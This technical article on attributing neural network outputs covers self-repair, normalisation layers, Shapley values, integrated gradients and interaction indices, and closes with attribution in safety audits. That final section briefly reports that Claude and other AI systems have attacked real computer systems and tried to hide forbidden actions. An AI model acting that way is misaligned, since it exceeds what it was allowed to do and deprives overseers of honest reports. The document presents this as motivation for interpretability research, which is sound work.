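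The size of the effect across many heads is harder to establish. Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect on each token and limited the result to between 0% and 100%. The average was around 30% across many layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect in total and LayerNorm restored 30%, LayerNorm would account for half of the self-repair. The limits also affect the average, because negative values count as 0% and values above 100% count as 100%. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate.

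### Evidence from newer models

The share can be much smaller in larger models with RMSNorm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53–57% of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations towards their values for the opposite answer and measured how later neurons responded.

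Many of the later neurons compensated, but the change of scale explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked. They attribute most of it to the many later neurons that already oppose the core neurons in the unmodified model, in proportion to the strength of the core signal. Weakening the signal weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tested, 52 behaved this way.

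The 4.5% and the 30% aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons, mostly within their normal range, while Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a whole attention head. A smaller intervention changes the length of the residual stream less. Ahmad and colleagues also measured compensation by selected neurons rather than the full gap between direct and total effects. Still, their result shows that self-repair in current architectures can be almost entirely independent of the divisor.

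Massive activations are at the other extreme. They are a few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. In the vector (1, 1, 100), setting the 100 to zero makes the other two entries about 70 times larger after normalisation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of setting four such entries to zero at the inputs of the full-attention layers, in two models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The divisor is either recomputed after the change or frozen at its value from before. The table shows the scores on SWDE, a test of extracting information from web pages.

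| Model | Unmodified | Entries removed, live divisor | Entries removed, frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 30.5% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| 1.3B | 53.1% | 41.4% | 19.5% |

Rescaling the other entries caused almost all of the damage on this test in the smaller model but reduced the damage in the larger one. The contrast was milder in the averages over four tests, where freezing the divisor raised the smaller model's average from 4.5% to 15.2% and lowered the larger model's from 28.9% to 22.3%. It is therefore not safe to assume that a live divisor always hides or always exaggerates a component's importance.

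### Reasons to freeze the scale anyway

Freezing the scale separates a component's own contribution to a word's logit from its influence on the size of all the logits. This helps identify which component supplied a name or a fact. The direct effects of all components also add up to the logit, apart from any constants, while their total effects generally do not.

Freezing LayerNorm can also remove an artefact of ablation. Replacing a head's output with zeros may give the residual stream a length that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting change of scale is weak evidence about the head's ordinary role. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either freezing LayerNorm during ablation or replacing the output with something other than zeros.

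Gong and colleagues show that freezing the scale can make a search more accurate. They looked for the backup heads in GPT-2 Small's name task by removing the primary heads and checking which other heads became more important. They scored the search by the probability that a known backup head ranks above another head, which was 0.941 with live scales and 0.983 with frozen ones. With frozen scales, the backup heads kept 81% of their increase in importance, while the average change for the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. The live scale had therefore been adding a small increase to heads that weren't backups.

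Comparing live and frozen results can also rule out an explanation. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports an effect that is positive in a Qwen2.5 model and negative in a Llama3.2 model. Both signs stayed the same when the researchers froze the final RMSNorm divisor, so that divisor can't explain why the signs differ.

The argument for freezing the scale is weakest when the goal is to explain the model's confidence. Entropy neurons change the scale during ordinary use, so their influence on it is part of their function rather than an artefact of removing them. For a change at the final residual stream, an analyst can report both D and T without running the model again, because the formula for |v − c|² gives the new length from two dot products per component (after subtracting the mean, for LayerNorm).

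## Reporting interactions instead of splitting them

In the running example at (3, 4), with a zero baseline, the Shapley value splits the joint effect of −0.4 equally between the two inputs. An analyst could instead report three numbers: 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −0.4 for the pair. These numbers show that x₂ has no effect by itself and matters only because it reduces x₁'s effect.

### What a set adds beyond its subsets

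This works for any number of inputs. Let v(S) again be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The interaction of S is

a(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), over all subsets T of S

For a pair, the interaction a({i, j}) is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). In general, a(S) is v(S) minus the interactions of all smaller subsets of S, so the interactions of S and its subsets add up to v(S). Mathematicians call a the Möbius transform of v, and game theorists call a(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that a is the only full list of interactions that satisfies four fairly weak axioms.

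*The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang, 2023) showed that many attribution methods are weighted sums of these interactions. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, while leave-one-out gives each member the full interaction.

Redundant inputs, like scale factors, can produce a negative interaction. If two attention positions carry the same information, each has an interaction of 1 on its own and the pair has an interaction of −1, because the second position adds nothing to the first. The single terms distinguish this from the scale-factor case, since either position can produce the output alone and x₂ cannot.

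### A divisor creates interactions of every order

With a third input, the function is x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), again without the tiny stabiliser. The output is 0.577 at (1, 1, 1), 1 with x₁ alone, 0.707 with x₁ and one other input, and 0 whenever x₁ is absent. The interactions are therefore 1 for x₁, −0.293 for each pair that contains x₁, and +0.163 for all three. The triple term is positive because the vector is already longer when the third input is added, so the output falls by less than it did when the second was added.

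A list that stops at pairs adds up to 0.414 and leaves 0.163 unexplained. More inputs make this worse. With ten inputs of 1, the output is 0.316, but the sums are:

| Largest sets in the list | Sum of the list |
|---|---|
| Single inputs | 1 |
| Pairs | −1.64 |
| Triples | 4.24 |
| Sets of four | −5.06 |
| All ten | 0.316 |

Interactions appear at every order. The interaction of x₁ with m other inputs is the m-th difference of the sequence 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, and so on, and these differences alternate in sign and are never zero. By contrast, the plain product abc with a zero baseline has only one interaction, of size abc. The division and the square root create the higher orders here. A shared factor alone doesn't always do so, since (x₁ + x₂)x₁ has no interactions beyond pairs, however many other inputs are added to the sum.

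The size of the interaction also depends on the baseline. Between (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have the same length, the pair's interaction accounts for only −0.014 of the total change of −0.2. An analyst who compares two similar prompts may therefore lose little by ignoring interactions at a normalisation layer.

### Where the indices put the remainder

An interaction index gives scores to sets of up to k inputs and has to put the higher-order interactions somewhere. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave every interaction below order k untouched and push the rest into the sets of size k. Such a set S scores

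Σ_T a(T) / C(|T|, k), over all sets T that contain S

where C(|T|, k) is the number of subsets of size k in T. With k = 2, each of the three pairs receives a third of the triple term.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favours the largest sets and judges single inputs only by what they do alone. In one of their examples, each of 11 people adds 1 to a payoff and each pair subtracts 0.2, except that one person working alone earns nothing. All 11 together also earn nothing, so Shapley-Taylor scores every person and every pair at zero, even though a group of five would earn 3. The objection applies to normalisation layers, where a lone input is the least realistic state. At (0.1, 4), Shapley-Taylor gives x₁ a score of 1, although the output is 0.025.

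Faith-Shap instead chooses the scores E_T that best predict the output for every subset. It minimises

Σ_S μ(S) · ( v(S) − Σ_T E_T )², where T runs over subsets of S with at most k members

The weight μ(S) is proportional to 1 / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)), and the prediction must be exact for the empty set and the full set. For k = 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley value. At (1, 1, 1), the two indices compare as follows:

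| Set | Möbius transform | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.973 |
| x₂ or x₃, each | 0 | 0 | −0.027 |
| x₁ with x₂ or x₃, each | −0.293 | −0.239 | −0.211 |
| x₂ with x₃ | 0 | +0.054 | +0.082 |
| All three | +0.163 | | |
| Sum | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Both interaction indices are positive for x₂ and x₃, although these two produce nothing without x₁. A reader who doesn't know that each value includes a triple term could easily misunderstand it.

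Refitting the pairwise scores leaves a much smaller remainder, however. Tsai and colleagues call the best pairwise fit with equal weight on every subset Faith-Banzhaf. For the ten inputs of 1, it explains 99.6% of the variance of the output across subsets and predicts 0.304 for the full input, close to the true 0.316. Most of that fit doesn't depend on the pairwise terms, since single scores alone explain 97% of the variance, mainly by capturing whether x₁ is present. Still, the wild sums in the earlier table come from extrapolating from nearly empty vectors, and a pairwise list can describe a scale factor well if the analyst fits it to fuller vectors.

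Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid subsets altogether. Their Integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients to the integrated-gradients score itself, to find how much input j contributes to the score of input i. For i ≠ j and a zero baseline,

Γᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at the point αβx) dα dβ

The pair's interaction is Γᵢⱼ + Γⱼᵢ, and the rest of each input's score is its main effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that even a pure product x₁x₂ gets main effects, with half of it going to the pair and a quarter to each input. They propose a corrected version of Integrated Hessians that assigns the single and pair interactions exactly and uses the original method only for the rest.

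At a normalisation layer, the method inherits the problem of the stabiliser e. Working out the integral for the running example gives:

| e | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +3.51 | −2.51 | −0.40 | 0.6 |
| 0.000001 | +3.84 | −3.06 | −0.18 | 0.6 |
| 0.0000001 | +4.13 | −3.66 | +0.12 | 0.6 |

The −0.40 in the first row matches the Möbius transform only by coincidence. In the third row, the interaction has the opposite sign, although the output is almost the same.

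Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, return to one score per input but add up only the positive interactions, so that redundancy and saturation don't lower the scores of important inputs. This is the wrong fix for a scale factor. In the running example, their method gives x₂ a score of 0, because the only effect of x₂ is a negative interaction. At (1, 1, 1) it gives x₂ a score of +0.027, although adding x₂ never raises the output. Chang and colleagues advise care where a fall in the output is meaningful.

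### Interactions relative to ordinary inputs

All of these lists depend on a single baseline. In a LessWrong post, *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris proposed replacing this baseline with a distribution of ordinary inputs. Their paper *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023) gives the definitions.

The Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD) explains one output. For inputs x and y, let X and Y be random draws from ordinary data. E_X and E_Y average over one draw, E_X E_Y over independent draws, and E_XY over draws that come from the same example. The output f(x, y) is then the sum of four terms:

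- the average output, E_XY f(X, Y)
- for x: E_Y f(x, Y) − E_X E_Y f(X, Y)
- for y: E_X f(X, y) − E_X E_Y f(X, Y)
- for the pair: f(x, y) − E_Y f(x, Y) − E_X f(X, y) + 2 E_X E_Y f(X, Y) − E_XY f(X, Y)

If the data contain only one example, these are the Möbius interactions with that example as the baseline. If f is xy, the pair's term is the product of x's and y's deviations from their means, minus the covariance of X and Y.

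The Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD) explains the average output instead. For two inputs, it has two parts: the average over independent draws and a "generalized covariance", E_XY f − E_X E_Y f, which measures how much the average changes because the inputs vary together.

Suppose ordinary inputs to the running example are (3, 4) and (4, 3), equally often. The average output is 0.7, while drawing the two values independently would give 0.7036, so the generalized covariance is −0.0036. The GWPD of the output at (3, 4) is 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0. The 3 and the 4 do interact, but the pair's term is zero because they interact only as much as in the average example. At (3, 3) the output is 0.7 − 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.007. The pair's term is now 0.007 because the two values, though each is familiar, have not occurred together. MacLeod and colleagues hope to detect anomalies by looking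 for interactions that did not occur on well-supervised data. They provide proofs and code but no test on a trained model.

The more immediately useful part of the post may be its warning that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. It suggests a check that takes little compute and that Edin and colleagues later used on attention scores: comparing the effect of removing parts together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A difference reveals an interaction, but equal numbers don't rule one out, because interactions can cancel.

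### The price of a longer list

The full list of interactions among 20 inputs has about a million terms. Listing only pairs is more manageable, but GPT-2 Small's 158 components (144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and two embeddings) still form 12,403 pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected a few influential words with an ordinary attribution method, then calculated interactions only among those. This saves time but can discard an input whose own score is near zero because of an interaction.

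*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for large interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs without checking every set. For the phrase "never fails" in a film review, scores for individual words make both words look positive, while SPEX assigns the effect to the pair. The search succeeds only if few interactions matter and those involve few inputs. SPEX uses a Fourier transform because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. Computing one Möbius interaction of ten inputs requires adding and subtracting 1,024 model outputs, so independent errors of 0.01 in the outputs become an error of about 0.32 in the interaction.

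SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by training decision trees to imitate the model and reading the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full list on two tasks. They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers. They could remove more heads using these interactions than using scores for single heads.

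Other evidence also suggests that interactions are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports sparse interactions for two language models on a text-classification dataset. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) finds them for queries and keys, using features that a separate network extracts from the activations. But neither result isolates a normalisation layer, where the divisor links x₁ to every other input. In the example with ten equal inputs, all nine pairs that contain x₁ have the same interaction, and a list of the largest terms is a poor way to show this simple pattern.

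Long lists of interactions are also hard to read. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that an index exactly recovers a function's interactions if the index's order is at least as high as that of the interactions. For a divisor, this requires the full list. In their plots, they divide each interaction equally among its inputs and show each order as a separate bar segment, so the total height of a feature's bars is again its Shapley value.

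### The scale factor as a separate item

A much shorter report gives each component's direct share at a typical scale, followed by one multiplier for the actual scale. If vectors in the running example usually have length 4, the direct shares at (3, 4) are 0.75 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The vector's actual length is 5, so the multiplier is 4/5, or 0.8, which gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For n components, this report takes n + 1 numbers. It doesn't have to divide a joint effect among the components, because the scale multiplies the shares instead of being added to them.

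For a language model's final layer, reporting the interaction means giving the direct logit attributions and stating how the overall scale differs from usual, for example that all logits are 20% smaller. This shows which components contributed to a word's logit and whether the prediction was less confident than usual. The typical scale is still a baseline, but a mild assumption, because it can be averaged over ordinary text and is never close to zero.

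The report doesn't show which components set the scale. An entropy neuron still has a direct share near zero, and the multiplier includes its effect without attributing it to the neuron. Opposing effects can also cancel in the multiplier. The scale factor doesn't change from (4, 3) to (3, 4), although the fall in x₁ alone would have raised it by 18% and the rise in x₂ alone would have lowered it by 12%.

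A second table can fill this gap for the final normalisation. The squared length of a sum of component outputs cₖ is the sum of all their dot products, so it contains no interactions beyond pairs. If w is the direction that the output reads, the output with only the components in S present is

v(S) = Σ_k (w · cₖ) / √( Σ_j Σ_k cⱼ · cₖ ), with j and k in S

apart from constants and the stabiliser. (For LayerNorm, the analyst subtracts each component's mean first.) The direct shares and the dot products therefore determine every interaction of every order. For GPT-2 Small that is 158 shares and 12,561 dot products in place of 2¹⁵⁸ outputs, and the analyst gets them all from a single run. In the running example, the numerators 3 and 0 and the dot products 9, 16 and 0 are enough to reproduce 1, 0 and −0.4.

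Softmax attention is even simpler because its denominator is a plain sum. When any set of positions is removed, the head's output depends only on two quantities for each remaining position, exp(zⱼ) and exp(zⱼ) times the value.

These shortcuts describe one division at a time. Removing a component from an early layer also changes the outputs of later layers, so the dot products from the original run no longer apply. GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, each with its own divisor for every token, so listing every scale for a 100-token prompt would take 2,500 multipliers, not counting those for the attention heads.

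## What the axioms decide

A list of interactions doesn't divide joint effects among the components, but many uses of attribution need a single score for each component. In the running example at (3, 4), with a zero baseline and e = 0.00001, x₁ scores +0.8 under the Shapley value and +3.31 under integrated gradients. Both methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance. Supporters of each method also cite a theorem showing that it is the only one to satisfy some reasonable list of axioms. To compare the theorems, it helps to find the axiom in each list that rules out the other method.

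### The uniqueness claim for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use the straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other path between the two points also gives scores that add up to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call all such methods path methods. They say that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, citing a theorem Eric Friedman proved about sharing a project's costs. They also say that only the straight line satisfies symmetry. They admit that the Shapley value satisfies all these axioms too, because it averages over several paths, so the straight line is the unique choice only among methods that use a single path.

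Both steps have a gap. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that Friedman's theorem assumes that cost never falls when someone demands more and that cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as an input grows, so its attribution scores must be allowed to be negative. If negative scores are allowed, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

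For example, take a path that switches x₂ on, then x₁ on, then x₂ off, then x₁ off, and then switches both on again in the original order. Each input's score is the sum of the output changes at its own steps, which gives 0.2 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. The scores sum to 0.6, as completeness requires, but x₂'s score is positive even though a larger x₂ always lowers the output. Each extra on-off cycle moves another 0.4 from x₁'s score to x₂'s.

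Lundstrom and colleagues close this gap with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature score below zero if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The path with the extra lap breaks this axiom because it splits the product 1 × 1 into scores of 2 and −1. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, the new axiom allows only averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

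The axioms still allow a wide range of scores at a normalisation layer. On a monotone path, x₂ can't score above zero, so x₁ scores at least 0.6. The highest score for x₁ comes from a path that keeps x₂ at about √2 times x₁, where the output is most sensitive to x₁. For e = 0.00001, this path gives x₁ a score of 3.35. Averages of paths can produce any score in between. The straight line to (3, 4) keeps x₂ at 1.33 times x₁, so integrated gradients give x₁ nearly the highest score the axioms allow, while the Shapley value is near the lowest.

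The gap in the second step concerns the symmetry axiom. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that this axiom restricts the path only if two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. They construct a method that uses a straight line in that case and a curve otherwise. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it, but it refutes the uniqueness claim.

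Lerma and Lucas also show that the original proof of completeness assumes too little. Their own proof requires the function's steepness to have an upper limit, which is 1/√e, or 316, in the running example. Without e, the output jumps at the origin, and integrated gradients from zero have no finite values.

### Four repaired theorems

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove four theorems, each showing that integrated gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies its assumptions. At least one assumption in each theorem excludes the Shapley value.

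| Assumption that excludes the Shapley value | What it requires | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Single monotone path | The scores come from one path, not an average of several | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance |
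| Symmetric monotonicity | If one function is at least as sensitive to an input as another function is to some other input, everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit of change is at least as high | Linearity, completeness, dummy, and an extension to functions with kinks |
| Rule for products of powers | Inputs share x₁²x₂ in proportion to their exponents, 2 to 1 | Scores of Taylor approximations approach the scores of the function |

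In the first theorem, affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If units and zero points don't matter, an analyst can rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so the path must have the same shape for all inputs and baselines. The rescaled inputs all have equal values and equal baselines, so symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the function (x₁ + x₂)³, which equals 216 at (5, 1). Integrated gradients assign 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46. The function is equally sensitive to both inputs everywhere, so the Shapley value violates symmetric monotonicity as well as proportionality.

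The Shapley value and the integrated gradient differ in how finely they divide the inputs. If we cut every input into m equal pieces and treat each piece as a separate player, the total Shapley value of an input's pieces approaches its integrated gradient as m grows, provided the function is smooth. In the running example, x₁ scores 0.8 when it is a single piece, 0.96 when both inputs are cut in two, and 3.31 in the limit.

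The case for proportionality therefore depends on whether a small piece of an input should count as a player. It should if the inputs are dollars in a joint investment, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible there than in machine learning. The axiom is harder to justify for an attention head, which researchers usually remove or replace as a whole.

The theorem about products of powers doesn't help at a normalisation layer with a zero baseline, because it needs the Taylor series around the baseline to converge all the way to the input. In the running example, the series converges only while x₁² + x₂² is less than e, and at (3, 4) this sum is 25.

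### The Shapley value and its namesakes

Shapley's own theorem uses completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, but it applies to games in which each player is either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy these four axioms when inputs can take any value. To single out the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, they add affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity says that if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not lower its score. (Their proof also borrows from cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues repair it with non-decreasing positivity.)

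Integrated gradients violate demand monotonicity in the running example. Raising x₁ from 3 to 6 increases the output from 0.6 to 0.83 but lowers the integrated-gradients score of x₁ from 3.31 to 2.73. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.80 to 0.92. For a normalisation layer, this seems a better reason to prefer the Shapley value than proportionality is to prefer integrated gradients, because an analyst who sees a component and the output both grow is unlikely to expect the component's score to fall.

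No method can satisfy both axioms along with the rest of the list, because adding one leaves only the Shapley value and adding the other leaves only integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which of two methods is correct "usually ill-posed", since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best method exists.

An analyst who chooses the Shapley value must still define the model's output when only some inputs are present. The analyst can replace missing inputs with a fixed baseline, draw the baseline at random, or average the model's output over all data that match the inputs present. Sundararajan and Najmi list many such definitions from the literature and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". Averaging over matching data can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. When Sundararajan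 and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten features, this method gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

The same can happen at a normalisation layer. Suppose the data consist of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) in equal numbers, and the analyst freezes the divisor at 5. The output then depends only on x₁. But x₂ = 4 occurs only with x₁ = 3, so for the vector (3, 4), averaging over matching data gives x₁ and x₂ a score of −0.05 each. Random baselines give −0.1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

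Freezing the divisor also changes the game. With a zero baseline, the Shapley value of x₂ is −0.2 when the divisor varies with the input and 0 when it is frozen. Each result satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own game, but the axioms don't determine which game to use.

### What a complete score can't reveal

Even a method that satisfies every axiom on a list may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes by a limited amount, for example whether a higher credit score would improve the chance of a loan. This person must use only the attribution scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as the model's output rising or falling. They prove that no complete and linear method guarantees a better result than guessing.

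The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With x = 0 as the baseline, every complete method therefore gives x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions, even though the first is rising there and the second is falling.

The theorem assumes that the baseline, or at least part of it if it is a distribution, lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. The method needs to be linear only in the weak sense that, if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

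This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For one simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, they proved that complete and linear methods get the direction of the local effect wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley method, performed close to chance in almost all tests. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

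For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 evaluations detect a relevant effect over 90% of the time and never produce a false positive.

A variation on the running example shows the problem at a normalisation layer. Let the output be (x₁ + x₂) / √(e + x₁² + x₂²), where e is a small stabilising constant. At (4, 3) the output is 1.4. A small increase in the 4 lowers the output, because the vector's length grows proportionally faster than the sum, yet the Shapley value of the 4 from a zero baseline is +0.7. Its integrated gradient is +0.12 for e = 0.00001, +0.01 for e = 0.000001 and −0.10 for e = 0.0000001, so the sign depends on e. The positive Shapley value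 isn't wrong, since removing the 4 lowers the output by 0.4, but it doesn't measure the effect of a small increase.

### Different axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, decide how to score those, and build up other functions from them. For two inputs between 0 and 1, one of their choices leads to

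score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the average output over all values of the other input. The running example has to be rescaled to fit, and (0.75, 1) has the same direction as (3, 4). The scores there are 0.82 for x₁ and 0.41 for x₂, with no noticeable effect of e. The average output over the whole square is 0.65, so the lower score of x₂ correctly indicates that it reduces the output. But the scores add up to 1.24 rather than 0.6, and an input that the model ignores would score the average output instead of zero.

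*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) adds an axiom that limits computation by letting the scores depend on at most 2n + 2 of the 2ⁿ outputs that the exact Shapley value needs. With four or more inputs, exactly one method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy, an equal split of pairwise interactions and a rule for comparing two inputs. The method averages each input's effect when it is added first and when it is added last. It then subtracts the sum of these averages from the total and divides the remainder equally among the inputs that had an effect in either position.

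The method equals the Shapley value if no interaction involves more than two inputs, and it came close to it in tests on house prices. But a divisor creates interactions of every order. For x₁ divided by the length of a vector of ten ones, the method needs 22 outputs instead of 1,024 and gives x₁ a score of 0.63, compared with a Shapley value of 0.50. The score is higher mainly because the method gives the unrealistic state with x₁ alone a weight of one half, while the Shapley value gives it one tenth.

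*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The paper includes a version of the proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. Averaging over many trained models makes the scores fairer but gives up completeness within groups of collinear features. This result concerns the choice among models, while the disagreement over a scale factor arises even within a single model.

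### Must the scores add up?

Defenders of completeness argue that a share is part of a total, so scores with no limit on their size aren't shares. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that completeness is useful in practice when people use the network's output as a number, such as an insurance premium, rather than just to pick the top label.

The total to be divided depends on the baseline. In the running example, it is 0.6 from a zero baseline and −0.2 from the baseline (4, 3), so the user has to choose a baseline before calculating shares. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction.

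Completeness doesn't limit the size of the scores, though the argument also assumes it does. Scores of opposite sign can both grow in size while their sum stays the same, and the integrated gradients of +3.31 and −2.71 do so without limit as e shrinks. Leave-one-out isn't complete, yet none of its scores can exceed the gap between the model's highest and lowest outputs, because each score is a difference between two outputs. The Shapley value has the same limit because it averages such differences. Defenders who want bounded scores therefore have a reason to measure differences between outputs, but not to insist on completeness.

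Critics reply that there may be no sensible way to divide a joint effect. Nothing in the running example shows how much of the joint loss of 0.4 belongs to each input. They conclude that no reasonable method can be complete and that attribution should do without the completeness axiom. Some have the same doubt about dividing credit for decisions in general.

The critics' premise is convincing. Equal splitting is a convention that follows from treating the inputs symmetrically, and a firm may use it to set bonuses without believing it has discovered a fact. But their conclusion is too broad, because a list of interactions satisfies completeness without dividing the joint effect. Their argument counts against forcing that effect into one score per input.

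Leave-one-out is incomplete because its scores sum to 0.2 instead of 0.6, but this doesn't make it any worse at predicting the effect of removing one input.

If two attention positions carry the same information, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0 while the output is 1. The only sign of a problem in the scores is that they don't add up to the output, so the sum is worth checking even for a method that isn't complete. Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it, since integrated gradients pass for every value of e.

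The large, unstable scores appear only when the model divides by the length, not when it outputs the length itself. The length of (3, 4) is 5. Integrated gradients divide it into 1.8 and 3.2, and the Shapley value divides it into 2 and 3, with no visible effect of e. Leave-one-out gives 1 and 2.

### The methods axiom by axiom

The table compares the methods using a fixed baseline. Gradient times input uses the difference between the input and the baseline. The last column describes the same calculation with the divisor frozen, where the result is judged as an attribution of the model's actual output.

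| Axiom | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on the program |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on the program |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on the program |
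| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Proportionality | yes | yes | no | no | no |

One example accounts for most of the failures in the last column. If a program divides a vector by its length, squares the entries and adds them up, the result is always 1 (apart from the stabiliser), so no input affects it. For the vector (3, 4), with the divisor frozen at 5, gradient times input still gives the 3 a score of 0.72 and the 4 a score of 1.28. This violates the dummy axiom and also implementation invariance, because the same method would give both inputs a score of 0 on a program that returns 1 directly.

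The frozen scores satisfy the axioms for a different function. At (3, 4), freezing the divisor replaces the running example with x₁/5. Because this function is linear, every method in the table gives it the same scores (0.6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ with a zero baseline), and every axiom holds. An analyst can reasonably choose to explain x₁/5, but the substitute function changes with the input. At (6, 8) it is x₁/10, so comparing frozen scores across two prompts usually means comparing attributions of two different functions.

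## Attribution in safety audits

A safety audit of a language model might examine why the model did something harmful, or whether some part of it could cause harm later. Attribution scores can narrow the list of possible causes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, needs such tools. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its context drove the decision, and the second of these is an attribution question.

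Anthropic's published attribution methods freeze the scale factors, so in the running example they would explain x₁/5.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the current version and applied it to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build a graph, researchers first train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The graph connects the prompt's tokens to the active features, and those features to the possible next tokens.

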